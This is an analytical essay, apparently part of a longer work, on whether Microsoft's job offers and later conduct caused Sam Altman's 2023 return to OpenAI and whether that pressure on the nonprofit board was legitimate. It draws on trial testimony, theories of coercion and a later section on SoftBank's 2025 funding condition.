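Microsoft could also have kept its offer private, as it did on Saturday. This would have changed less than it seems, because the private plan was probably already affecting the negotiations. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 text messages that Altman and Murati exchanged between early Sunday evening and Monday morning. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree to "a configuration". He added that he and Nadella had told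 D'Angelo it would not work and that they needed to start preparing for "plan b". If plan b was the Microsoft subsidiary, as seems likely, one director may have known before the public announcement that Altman had somewhere to go.

Finally, Microsoft could have firmly backed Emmett Shear, the board's new chief executive, while still promising jobs to anyone who left OpenAI. It could have asked staff to give Shear a few weeks and waited that long to hire Altman. Nadella publicly welcomed Shear, but he was hiring Altman at the same time, so his support was much weaker than this.

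The rest of this section mainly compares what happened with no offer at all, which is the usual meaning of "but for the offer".

### How the offer reached the directors' reasoning

Helen Toner gave the most direct evidence. She testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). She added that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Toner has a reason to prefer this account, since it places part of the cause outside the boardroom, but she was also admitting under oath that outside pressure moved a board designed to withstand it.

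According to her testimony, the offer made the directors surer that staff would leave. Her remark about the mission suggests that it also affected where they would go. During the same text exchange, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the board a letter from the employees. Murati replied that it "wouldn't matter", that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and that they just did not want Altman's "hand on agi". If Murati was right, the directors could have accepted a mass departure that scattered OpenAI's researchers among several companies, because Altman would have lost his laboratory. This fits Toner's remark to the executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission.

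The offer made that position much harder to hold. The staff could now regroup under Altman inside Microsoft, with its computing power and licences to OpenAI's technology, and no nonprofit board above them. Nadella told Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". At the trial, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he said he had wanted to maintain confidence in the technology if OpenAI imploded. "It all just doesn't disappear," he said. A director trying to keep Altman away from AGI therefore had a reason to give in.

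This reading is an inference. Murati opposed the directors when she wrote the messages describing their attitude, and it is unclear whether she wrote them before or after Nadella's announcement.

Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, told the jury that she signed the employee letter only because she feared her colleagues would end up at Microsoft without Altman. She thought Microsoft would be even less devoted to AI safety, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. In her case, Microsoft's offer led her to sign by making the alternative to Altman's return look worse. Her motive may not have been common, since she was one of 745 signatories and was called by Musk's lawyers. But her testimony shows that the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many people wanted to work for Microsoft, because the letter threatened a move there and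 she signed it to prevent one.

In their letter, the signatories relied on Microsoft's offer. But Altman's question to Murati suggests that staff were already preparing a letter. If so, employees might have sent some version of it without Microsoft's offer, though the offer supplied its most effective threat.

### What was already pushing the board

In his defence, Nadella testified that he offered jobs because employees were already planning to quit together, and Friday's resignations and pledges support his order of events. But the offer could still have affected what the directors did next.

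Altman's allies also organised without Microsoft's help. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives told the directors at one meeting that the executive team would quit unless they explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes. Tasha McCauley testified that she had joined a board "structured to resist pressure from investors". After the firing, she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup", according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

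The directors were considering Altman's return well before Sunday night. Reporters wrote on 18 November that the board had agreed in principle to resign and let him back, but had then missed a deadline to do so. On Sunday, when Murati told Altman the directors were now convinced he should go, he asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

The directors chose Shear that evening, although they already faced the resignations, the executives' ultimatum and the investors' lobbying. Their choice is the best evidence that those pressures were not enough by themselves, but it is not conclusive because the pressures were still growing. Dozens more employees announced their resignations in response to Shear's appointment.

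Thrive had linked the $86 billion share sale to Altman's return, and the sale went ahead once he was back. Employees therefore had a financial reason to want him reinstated whether or not Microsoft made an offer. But anyone who quit would have given up the sale, so this motive does not explain why the directors should have believed that employees would quit.

**Rival employers.** Nadella said he wanted to stop OpenAI's people from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. On Monday morning Murati asked him for a public statement supporting the whole OpenAI team, because it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk). Salesforce was also publicly recruiting OpenAI's researchers. The rivals could have hired many of them, but they had no access to OpenAI's models and no prior agreement with Altman to take everyone.

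Asked in his deposition why he stopped supporting the firing, Ilya Sutskever answered, "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed" (Heath, 2026, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*). At the trial he blamed the instability that followed the firing and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". He probably began to fear this before Microsoft's public offer. The executives had warned the directors that OpenAI would not survive without Altman, and the employee letter quotes the directors' reply, so that meeting came before the letter. The letter began circulating only hours after Nadella's announcement.

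Murati thought Sutskever's signature was decisive. Early on Monday she texted Microsoft's Kevin Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". When Scott asked, "For real this time?", she replied that it seemed so, because Sutskever had signed. She was too optimistic, since the other three directors held out until late on Tuesday. They still had a majority on the four-member board and had lost only its unanimity and the support of OpenAI's best-known scientist.

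Sutskever's testimony does not settle whether Microsoft's offer changed the outcome. He described a fear that OpenAI would be destroyed, and by the time he signed, a mass move to Microsoft had become the most likely way for that to happen, so his fear was partly a fear of the offer. He also had vested shares at stake, worth about $4 billion at the time, though he testified that he was not worried about losing his equity.

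### The numbers behind the threat

Of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, 745 (97%) signed the letter. But signing was easy, and many signatories may not have intended to leave. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, so some may have signed to protect themselves.

Leaving could have been very expensive. In a text exchange with Altman and Nadella, Lightcap put the cost of paying employees for their equity at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. The average was about $32 million a head, but the equity was very unevenly distributed. Sutskever's holding alone equalled more than 120 average ones, and recent recruits probably had far less.

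These shares would have kept their value only if enough employees stayed. An average employee who resigned alone would have given up a share of a company valued at $86 billion, but if nearly everyone left, the shares would have been worth little even to those who stayed. Each employee's best choice therefore depended on what the others would do, which makes a mass threat hard to start but easy to sustain once people believe in it.

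Microsoft helped with both problems. Its announcement let each employee expect the others to go to the same place. Scott's later promise to match their compensation reduced what they would lose by leaving. Employees could also have gathered at a new company under Altman, but it would have had to raise money, find scarce computing chips and rebuild the technology before it could replace what they had given up.

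### The board's errors as a rival cause

According to California Insider, Altman said on a podcast that the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a kind of governance failure. The directors themselves caused much of that failure.

The directors had not prepared their case for firing Altman. Toner testified that they did not hear from Altman or Brockman, obtain their personnel files, or consult Microsoft or other investors. In *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever agreed that his memo had suggested speaking to particular colleagues, but said he knew of no discussion among the directors about doing so. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way" about the firing. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that at the trial he also criticised the board for accepting "legal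 advice that wasn't very good".

The directors had not secured a successor either. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she did not tell her staff this when she was interim chief executive. Toner called her "remarkably passive" and said that "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati testified that the board had not followed "a process that could be trusted" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). She was the first to sign the employee letter. Two other candidates reportedly turned the job down before Shear took it.

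Over the weekend after the firing, the directors considered merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic. Sutskever recalled that the proposal came on Saturday or Sunday and would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. He opposed it, the other directors were more favourable, and the talks ended quickly over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Toner called the merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". The directors were weighing it within days of firing Altman, which suggests that they had no plan for keeping the company running without him.

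Above all, the board gave no examples when it told staff on Sunday that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. If it had published the complaints about safety approvals and Murati had confirmed them, some employees might have sided with the board instead of signing the letter, and Microsoft would have had fewer people to hire.

The board's errors may well have been a but-for cause of the reversal, but this does not clear Microsoft, because an outcome can have several but-for causes. A burglary through an unlocked door, for example, depends on both the unlocked door and the burglar's decision to go in. The errors help explain why 97% of staff opposed the board, but not why the directors gave way on Tuesday, since they had already made most of these mistakes by Sunday evening and were still holding out then.

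### How much depends on the threat's credibility

Whether Microsoft's offer changed the outcome depends on whether the directors would have believed the threat without Microsoft. The calculation below illustrates this with hypothetical probabilities.

Suppose the directors were 90% likely to reverse their decision if they believed that most staff would leave, and 20% likely if they did not. If they were 95% likely to believe this with Microsoft's offer, the chance of a reversal was 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 86.5%. If they would have been only 50% likely to believe it without the offer, the chance of a reversal would have been 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 55%.

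In 1,000 hypothetical weekends like this one, all with the offer, the board would give way in 865. If the offer never made the board more stubborn, it would have given way in 550 of those 865 even without the offer. The offer made the difference in the other 315, or 36% of the reversals.

The calculation so far treats all mass departures the same. If the directors were less worried about staff scattering than about staff moving to Microsoft, the 90% figure should be lower without the offer. The last column of the table uses 60%.

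| Chance the directors believe the threat without Microsoft | Offer was a but-for cause, if they feared any mass exit equally | Offer was a but-for cause, if they feared a scattered exit less |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 68% |
| 50% | 36% | 54% |
| 80% | 12% | 40% |

Under the usual civil standard of "more likely than not", Microsoft's offer counts as a but-for cause only if the chance of belief without Microsoft was below about 33% in the middle column, or about 58% in the last column.

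The early resignations, the executives' ultimatum and the prospect of a new company under Altman make a figure of at least 50% reasonable, so Altman would probably have returned without Microsoft's offer. The chance that he would not have is still too large to dismiss. Toner's testimony and Murati's texts support the last column, where the odds are closer to even. The case that the offer sped up the reversal is stronger, because the directors rejected Altman on Sunday evening and gave way within two days of the announcement.

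The offer passes the NESS test more comfortably. An unexplained firing, a letter from almost the whole staff and a company ready to hire all of them were together very probably enough to move the board. Under the test, we can leave the share sale, the investors and the rival employers out of the set. If Microsoft is removed as well, the staff would have been threatening to leave without a particular place to go, and the directors could more easily have ignored them. The directors also chose Shear on Sunday evening, which shows that they had not already decided to give way.

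These results depend on what the offer is compared with. If Microsoft had made the same offer only in private, staff would probably have heard of it within hours, since the letter cited private assurances, and the reversal would have been almost as likely. Firm support for Shear might have made more difference by giving him time to win people over before the letter spread. He would still have had to do that without the executive team, and he would have needed to give an explanation that the directors had not given in public.

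## Judging whether Microsoft's pressure was legitimate

Microsoft's offer probably hastened Altman's return and may have decided it, but that does not settle whether the pressure was legitimate. A shop can ruin a competitor by cutting its prices without wronging it, and a blackmailer does wrong even if the victim refuses to pay. Kiener notes in *Coercion*, an entry for an encyclopedia of philosophy, that most theorists count an act as coercion only if the victim gives in to avoid the harm. Others look at the method, whether or not it worked. The second approach suits this case better, because Microsoft's executives had to act before they knew how the directors would respond. Pressure is legitimate in this sense if it wrongs neither the board nor the people whose interests the board served.

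### Threats, offers and baselines

In *Corporate AI Law*, a set of slides for a law class, Gadinis (2026) wrote of the crisis that "Microsoft threatens to hire them", while Nadella described a job offer. Both descriptions can fit the same act, because whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on what it is compared with.

The philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion", the starting point for most later work on the subject, distinguishes threats from offers using a baseline, which it defines as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Someone making a threat, unlike someone making an offer, proposes to leave the other person worse off than this baseline if they refuse.

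The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how to tell a threat from an offer. A conditional proposal sets out an outcome for each choice the recipient might make, and the test compares the outcome she likes less with the baseline. A robber who proposes to harm a passer-by unless she hands over her valuables is threatening her, because people who keep their valuables normally come to no harm. A travel agent who proposes to supply a holiday only if a customer pays is making an offer, because people normally go without free holidays.

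Nozick showed that "normal" is ambiguous. He imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. The promise is an offer compared with what usually happens (the predictive baseline), but a threat compared with what morality requires (the moral baseline), because the owner has no right to beat anyone. Nozick argued that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers.

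The later philosopher Michael Gorr went too far in wanting the recipient's preference to decide in every case whether a proposal is a threat. By that test, a utility that cuts off people who don't pay would be making coercive threats, because customers would prefer free electricity. Likewise, the directors' dislike of losing their staff cannot turn another company's job offers into threats.

### What the board could expect and what Microsoft owed it

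By any of these standards, Microsoft made OpenAI's employees an offer, but its position towards the directors is harder to classify. The published messages contain no proposal from Microsoft that the board reinstate Altman or lose its staff to Microsoft. The employees made that proposal in their letter, and Microsoft gave them somewhere to go. Microsoft came closest to making it on Sunday, when, by Altman's account, he and Nadella told Adam D'Angelo that a compromise under discussion would not work.

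The directors still faced a conditional choice, which Microsoft had helped to create. If they kept Altman out, Microsoft would employ him and any staff who followed him, whereas the staff would stay if the directors took him back. They presumably liked the first outcome less, so the question is how it compares with the baseline.

On the predictive baseline, the directors should have expected rich companies to bid for Altman, since researchers were scarce and several firms were recruiting OpenAI's people within days. They had less reason to expect that Microsoft, their main partner, which already had licences to their technology, would offer jobs to all 770 employees. The bid for Altman and Brockman left the board no worse off than a normal dismissal would have, but the promise of jobs for everyone probably left it worse off.

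The moral baseline depends on what Microsoft owed the board. OpenAI had warned investors in its paperwork that the Charter came first. On a narrow reading, this was a warning about financial risk, and Microsoft was as free as anyone else to recruit OpenAI's staff unless a contract term that isn't public barred it. A broader reading is that Microsoft had accepted a bargain meant to let the board override commercial interests, and so could not help make the board's decisions unworkable. American contract law gives the broader reading some support because it implies a duty of good faith, which forbids one party from destroying the other's benefit from the agreement. The verdict in Musk's case left the question open.

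Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) is still the usual starting point for scholars who favour a moral baseline. He held that a proposal is coercive only if the person making it threatens to leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, often by violating her rights, and she has no reasonable choice but to give in. *Legal and Extra-Legal Voluntariness* defends a similar test, drawn from the law of duress in contracts, and stresses that the two conditions are independent. If pressure were wrong simply because it left someone no choice, the argument would be circular.

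The condition about choice is easier to meet here. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, concludes that the board "had little choice but to acquiesce" or risk destroying the enterprise. Helen Toner thought the company's collapse could be consistent with its mission, but Microsoft's offer had made letting it collapse a much less attractive choice.

Wertheimer's test favours Microsoft on the condition about wrongness. An employer has no right to keep people who want to leave, so a company that hires them does not violate the employer's rights. Only the broad reading of the investment bargain would change that result.

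Kiener describes another kind of illegitimate proposal, in which someone ties a legitimate act to an unrelated demand. Anyone may report a crime to the police, but it is blackmail to threaten to report one unless the offender joins a clinical trial. Microsoft's conduct would have come close to this if Nadella had told the directors that he would stop recruiting once they reinstated Altman. No such message has appeared. The employees' letter did tie an act to a demand, but the two were related, since the employees were refusing to work for directors they did not trust.

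Some philosophers define coercion without any moral baseline. David Zimmerman, in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), held that coercion is wrong because it takes away freedom. In one of his cases, an employer offers starvation wages to a destitute person on an island while preventing anyone from building a boat. The wages are better than nothing, but the employer has blocked any better option. Microsoft had not trapped OpenAI's board in this way. Its exclusive right to supply cloud computing limited OpenAI's choices, but OpenAI had agreed to that in 2019, and Microsoft did not use it to stop the directors from hiring or keeping anyone.

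Joan McGregor's account, which focuses on bargaining power, is less favourable to Microsoft. In her view, a stronger party coerces a weaker one if the weaker depends on the stronger, the stronger can influence whether the weaker suffers a serious harm, and the stronger takes advantage of this. OpenAI's dependence was extreme. In an interview quoted in the Harvard chapter, Altman said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. By McGregor's standard, Microsoft probably did coerce the board, even without cutting off that access.

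Even if the pressure was coercive in this sense, it was not necessarily wrong. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing someone for a good reason, and philosophers who leave morality out of the definition of coercion accept that they must ask separately whether it was justified. Both approaches therefore lead back to what Microsoft owed the board and whether its reasons were good enough.

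### Disabling an institution

Theories of coercion deal mostly with one person's choice. But a board holds its powers on behalf of other people, so pressure on it can wrong people who never hear about it. Suppose a regulator opens an inquiry into a bank's lending, and the bank then offers every examiner a job at the same pay. Each examiner is better off and free to accept. If they all do, the regulator still has its legal powers but nobody to use them, and depositors lose their protection. The bank has done something wrong even if each job offer, taken alone, was innocent.

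On this view, an outsider wrongs an institution by knowingly making it unable to use a power it was created to have. Arguing with the directors, criticising them in public or asking a court to overrule them does not do this, because the institution can still decide.

Microsoft had notice that OpenAI's board could fire Altman. During 2023 Altman presented OpenAI's structure as a safeguard, and in June he told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) pairs this remark with a comment from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on existential risk. Ord said it turned out that the board couldn't fire Altman, "and that was bad."

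The comparison with the regulator is imperfect. The bank was the target of the inquiry, while OpenAI's directors had not accused Microsoft of anything. Microsoft was a customer and investor that wanted the old management back. The directors had also alienated their staff before Microsoft acted, and a board's power to dismiss a chief executive does not entitle it to everyone else's labour. An outsider disables an institution only by taking away something it could otherwise count on. The board could count on the computing and money that Microsoft had promised by contract, and Microsoft did not withdraw them. It could not count on its employees' loyalty, but it could perhaps count on its largest partner to give a new chief executive a fair start.

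### Nadella's defence

Nadella testified at the trial that he was "pretty surprised" by the firing and thought a director should have contacted him beforehand as OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", Courthouse News reported. He said he could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons and suspected some "jealousies". He called their handling of the firing "amateur city, as far as I was concerned."

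Nadella had customers to reassure, since Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and he had no substitute ready. He called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own teams, and had given its own researchers less computing power as a result. He also wanted to "hang on to the band" by keeping Altman's colleagues away from competitors.

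Nadella denied that Microsoft had been running OpenAI. He testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to intellectual property but no control of the company, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Redmondmag's *Nadella Testimony Sharpens Focus on Microsoft's Role in OpenAI-Musk Showdown*.

Most of this is credible. Microsoft did depend on OpenAI, and Nadella had worried about that long before the crisis. In an April 2022 email, which GeekWire reported from the trial, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft's software for its personal computers and lost control of the market it had created. The email explains why Microsoft would want a fallback, but it also shows that Microsoft's interest in who led OpenAI was partly that of a potential rival.

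Nadella's complaint about notice is weaker. He was asking for the treatment an investor gets in an ordinary company, which OpenAI's rules did not promise. A warning might have been wise, but the directors had reason to fear a leak.

### Changing the facts

One way to test these arguments is to keep Microsoft's conduct the same and change the facts about the firing. Suppose the directors had dismissed Altman because they knew of an urgent danger in a model and could not describe it publicly without making it worse. Or suppose Altman had been the cautious one and the directors had wanted to release products faster. If an argument holds only when one likes the result, it doesn't show whether the pressure was legitimate.

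| Argument | If the board had acted on an urgent danger | If the dismissed executive had been the cautious one |
|---|---|---|
| Employees may work where they like | Holds for them, but gives Microsoft no reason to rebuild the dangerous work | Holds |
| Customers depended on the service | Fails if the service was the danger | Holds |
| Staff would otherwise have joined rivals | Weak, since the danger would move to Microsoft instead | Holds, and Microsoft's critics would probably use it |
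| The directors would not explain themselves | Holds only if they had a fair chance to explain in private | Holds |
| The board's independence was the point of the design | Holds | Holds, though many critics would want to drop it |
| Microsoft judged candidates by its own commercial interests | Holds | Holds |

Microsoft's case for hiring the staff largely depends on there having been no urgent danger. Nadella had some grounds for believing there was none, since Brad Lightcap had told staff that safety practices were not the reason for the firing. But by Nadella's account he did not know the directors' reasons, so he could not rule out that they were serious.

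Many people who were appalled by Microsoft's pressure on OpenAI's board in November 2023 would have admired a backer that hired a cautious chief executive and his safety team after a board fired him. If so, they object to who won rather than to the pressure itself. People who defend board independence as a principle also have to defend it for boards they dislike.

A narrower rule holds whether or not the board had good reasons. An outsider with the power to make a board's decision unworkable should try to learn the reasons for it before using that power. If the board had found a danger, asking would give it a chance to say so. If it had dismissed a cautious executive for bad reasons, the outsider could act quickly once it knew. Acting without knowing the reasons is hard to defend unless waiting would do serious harm.

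### The subsidiary in reserve

By these standards, Microsoft did nothing wrong when it prepared the papers for a subsidiary on Saturday. A threat has to reach the person it is meant to influence, and the directors seem not to have known of the plan that day. The papers committed Microsoft to nothing, and a company that has handed much of its core research to a partner would be careless not to prepare when that partner's leaders are resigning. The plan also passes both reversals, since Microsoft could have dropped it if it had learned of a danger, or used it to shelter a cautious team.

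It is more doubtful that Microsoft was right to tell Altman it would offer him a laboratory if talks failed, because the news gave him less reason to compromise with the board. The day before, Microsoft had publicly said it was committed to Mira Murati and her team. Murati is unlikely to have felt betrayed, since she was in close touch with Altman and soon signed the letter demanding his return. But the directors might have taken Microsoft's public statements at face value and misjudged their position. Microsoft had no duty to reveal its plans to them, but it would have been in a stronger moral position if it had warned them privately about the offer, as it may have done with D'Angelo on Sunday.

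### The public offer

The directors had rejected Altman's return a few hours before Nadella announced that Microsoft was hiring him, so strictly speaking they had already decided. But it was unclear whether their decision would last, and Emmett Shear, their new chief executive, had not yet worked a day.

Microsoft's decision to hire Altman and Brockman was defensible. The board had fired Altman, Brockman had resigned, and both were free to work elsewhere. If Microsoft had turned them away, they would have started a company or joined a competitor, and the board's position would have been no more secure.

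Microsoft's assurance that it had room for all of OpenAI's employees is harder to justify. Nearly all of them still worked for OpenAI when they received it. Customers did not need it to keep using existing products, because Nadella had said on Friday that Microsoft had full access to everything it needed. Future models were a better reason, since they depended on the researchers. Even so, Microsoft could have hired people who had already resigned, promised the others jobs only if OpenAI failed, and asked Shear for a few weeks to find out what had happened. These steps would have protected most of what Nadella said he wanted to protect.

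Waiting was risky because rivals were calling OpenAI's researchers on Monday morning, and a research team is hard to reassemble once it has scattered. The directors had also had all weekend to explain themselves to Microsoft and had told Nadella almost nothing. Confidentiality may have stopped them from publishing their evidence, but it is less clear that it stopped them from describing it in private to the partner whose response mattered most. Nadella was wrong to act so hastily, but the directors made that mistake easier by telling him so little. The general assurance was premature, which is a less serious charge than coercion.

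Roberto Tallarita, a corporate-law scholar at Harvard, gave a sharper description in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). According to Matteo Gatti's review on the legal website Jotwell, Tallarita argued that hiring Altman with key members of his team was essentially like "buying" OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Even if a company writes strict limits into its own structure, another company can hire away its staff and use their knowledge without those limits.

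The figures support the comparison with a takeover. Microsoft's $25 billion estimate covered the employees' equity. The nonprofit and the outside investors would have received none of it, and the nonprofit would have been left with a company that had few employees. In an ordinary takeover, Microsoft would have had to negotiate with the board, which could have refused. Companies often hire whole teams from competitors, so the comparison does not by itself show that Microsoft acted wrongly. But it does show that employees' freedom to leave is an incomplete defence, because that freedom does not explain why a buyer should be able to proceed without the board's consent.

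Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, wrote on the day of Altman's return that "the money won". Microsoft could expect fewer surprises and less resistance to its wish for speed. It had also avoided absorbing OpenAI's staff, which regulators might have treated as a merger. Meyer was too optimistic about regulators, since Britain's began asking questions the next month. Microsoft's gain from the result is not evidence that it acted improperly. Nadella testified that he preferred Altman to stay at OpenAI, and the advantages Meyer described make that easy to believe.

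### Vetting the new directors

The theory of threats and offers barely applies to the messages of Tuesday 21 November, in which Microsoft's executives told Altman which board candidates they liked, because they made no proposal to the board. The worry is about conflict of interest and the board's power to choose its own successors.

Several facts count in Microsoft's favour. Altman asked for its advice, and a company with $13 billion at stake will have opinions about who governs its partner. The only suggestion of putting a Microsoft executive on the board was Kevin Scott's joke that he could resign for six months to join, and Nadella signalled that he disliked the message. Larry Summers's appointment showed that Microsoft did not always get its way.

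Nadella's remark that the board could have ignored him is less convincing than it looks. The board could ignore his advice only if it knew about it, and the old directors do not appear in the thread. Their power to reject candidates Altman proposed did not let them reconsider one he had already dropped because of Nadella's objection.

Nadella's reason for rejecting Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, their ties to Microsoft's competitors, makes this worse. An ordinary company would deal with such ties by asking the director to step out of certain discussions. Microsoft also applied the concern only to ties with its competitors, not to ties with itself. GeekWire's fuller account of the thread shows Brad Smith proposing Leslie Kilgore, a former marketing chief of Netflix. Scott agreed, noted that she was on the board of LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and called her "very reasonable". He also listed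 Jeff Weiner, LinkedIn's former chief executive. A charity that had to bargain with Microsoft had reason to be careful about ties to LinkedIn as well as ties to Amazon.

Nadella suggested no safety specialists for the board. He defended this by saying that safety was not the problem and that the challenge was to find a board with "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up."

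Much of the evidence supports his point about maturity, including Sutskever's and Murati's criticisms of the removal process. People who had run large organisations might well have handled it better. The executives' other suggestions included Ursula Burns, who had run Xerox, and Anne Sweeney, a former president of a Disney television group. They also included people with experience outside business: Sue Desmond-Hellmann had led a large charitable foundation, and Amy Rao was co-chair of Human Rights Watch.

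His claim that safety was not the problem is harder to accept, because he also said he never received a specific explanation. The directors' complaint about the GPT-4 approvals was about safety, and a director needs some knowledge of the subject to catch that kind of error. Experienced executives can acquire that knowledge or hire people who have it, but nobody in the thread raised the need.

Tallarita's article also complicates the criticism. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) summarises his argument that AI companies should look for "cognitive distance" on their boards, meaning directors who see the technology's risks differently from its builders. He thought the old board, with its many AI experts, may have had too little distance. The new one, drawn from mainstream business, may also have had too little. On this view, adding safety specialists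 would not have been enough, and Microsoft's fault was favouring people likely to see things as large companies do.

The objection to the vetting doesn't depend on why Altman was fired. If the directors had discovered a danger, the executive they accused would have been choosing his next overseers with help from the company that profited from his work, and even if Altman had been the cautious one, he and Microsoft would still have been selecting people to investigate him. Of everything Microsoft did that week, its part in choosing the directors is the hardest to defend. Nadella could easily have avoided it by sending his views to the old board, or to Shear, without involving Altman.

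### Whether any board could have held out

Microsoft could also argue that if the board had not lost to Microsoft, it would have lost to somebody else. Tallarita comes close to this view. He writes that a company serious about its social purpose must constrain both investors and executives, and that even then profit-seeking tends to get around the constraints. No corporate planner has yet designed a structure that prevents this. He doubts any company can be left to govern a catastrophic risk by itself, and thinks governments will have to do it.

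The Harvard chapter explains the weakness through "amoral drift", the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for how market pressure makes companies abandon social commitments. In their model of public companies, scattered shareholders feel little responsibility for the outcome, so they sell to a bidder who promises higher profits from dirtier methods, and boards adopt those methods themselves to avoid a takeover. OpenAI had protected itself against shareholders, but it paid its employees and Microsoft partly in claims on future profits, and both also supplied something it could not replace. The chapter calls such groups "superstakeholders". They wanted profit as much as any shareholder did, and unlike shareholders they could stop the company from working.

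This is a good account of why the board was weak, although its claims about what happened inside OpenAI are admittedly speculative. The chapter suggests remedies, such as giving employees fewer shares if the company misses safety goals, but notes that safety is hard to measure and that some harms may appear decades after the shares have vested. None of this excuses Microsoft. Economists can predict that companies in its position will usually protect their investment, but Nadella had several ways of doing that and chose among them over a weekend.

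Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who lost their seats, reached a similar conclusion about structure. They wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and called for regulation. Bret Taylor and Summers, by then on the board, replied in the same magazine that an outside review had found no safety concern behind the firing. Both pairs were defending their own decisions, and they disagree mainly about whether the old directors had good reason for the firing. Even if Taylor and Summers are right about that, it does not follow that investors should be able to undo a board's decision.

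Business schools disagreed about whom to blame. Warwick Business School's *OpenAI*, published within days, attributed the reversal to Microsoft's intervention in governance, but the evidence does not fully support that causal claim. *OpenAI*, from the Swiss school IMD, blamed the directors for "a howler of an own goal". They had wanted to slow AI development but had made people with safety concerns less likely to be heard.

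Fried and Reiter develop that criticism most fully in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They argue that directors who guard a mission may do too much, and not only too little, as most scholars fear, because they answer to nobody and gain nothing from getting it right. Their first example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could overrule the parent to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licence. Unilever faced boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several American states, and lost billions in market value. In 2022 it overrode the directors and gave the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream.

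Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the firing nearly wiped out the investors and may have made the company less safe, since some of its most safety-minded researchers later left. They generalise from only two failures. They also count the reaction to the firing as part of the harm the directors caused. That is fair as advice to directors, who should foresee how staff and investors will respond, but it doesn't help us judge Microsoft, because its response was one of the things the directors had to foresee.

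Their remedy is more useful here. They contrast OpenAI with its competitor Anthropic, whose mission is overseen by a trust that can appoint directors. In the structure they describe, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. This gives investors more formal power than Microsoft ever had over OpenAI's board. But this limit on the trust's power is part of the design, so anyone deciding how far to rely on the trust can take it into account. Microsoft's power to help undo a dismissal was not in any agreement with the board, and people who relied on Altman's assurance that the board could fire him had no reason to allow for it.

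## Judging SoftBank's funding condition and Microsoft's approval right in 2025

In November 2023 Microsoft used power that no agreement with the nonprofit board had given it. In 2025 SoftBank relied on its funding condition and Microsoft on its right to approve changes to OpenAI's structure, both of which OpenAI had accepted in writing. The backers could still have misused these powers by demanding something a charity should not give up or by leaving the board no real choice.

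### SoftBank's terms

On 31 March 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI Global, the company that ran OpenAI's business, at a valuation of $260 billion before the new money. SoftBank planned to pass $10 billion to co-investors and pay the other $30 billion itself.

SoftBank published no condition about OpenAI's structure for the $10 billion due in April. The December payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI Global completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025 or, "in certain circumstances", early 2026. Otherwise it would be $10 billion. SoftBank did not explain which circumstances would allow the extra time.

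In finance, a waterfall is the order in which a company shares out its profits, with each group paid in full before the next gets anything. At OpenAI, investors and employees collected profits up to their caps, and the nonprofit got the rest. Recapitalizing the waterfall meant replacing these ranked claims with shares, whose returns have no cap.

In keeping with this plan, SoftBank bought rights that would turn into preferred shares of a new company once OpenAI met the condition, and then into common stock if that company went public. If the company failed, the preferred shares would let SoftBank recover its investment ahead of ordinary shareholders.

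### How much money depended on the condition

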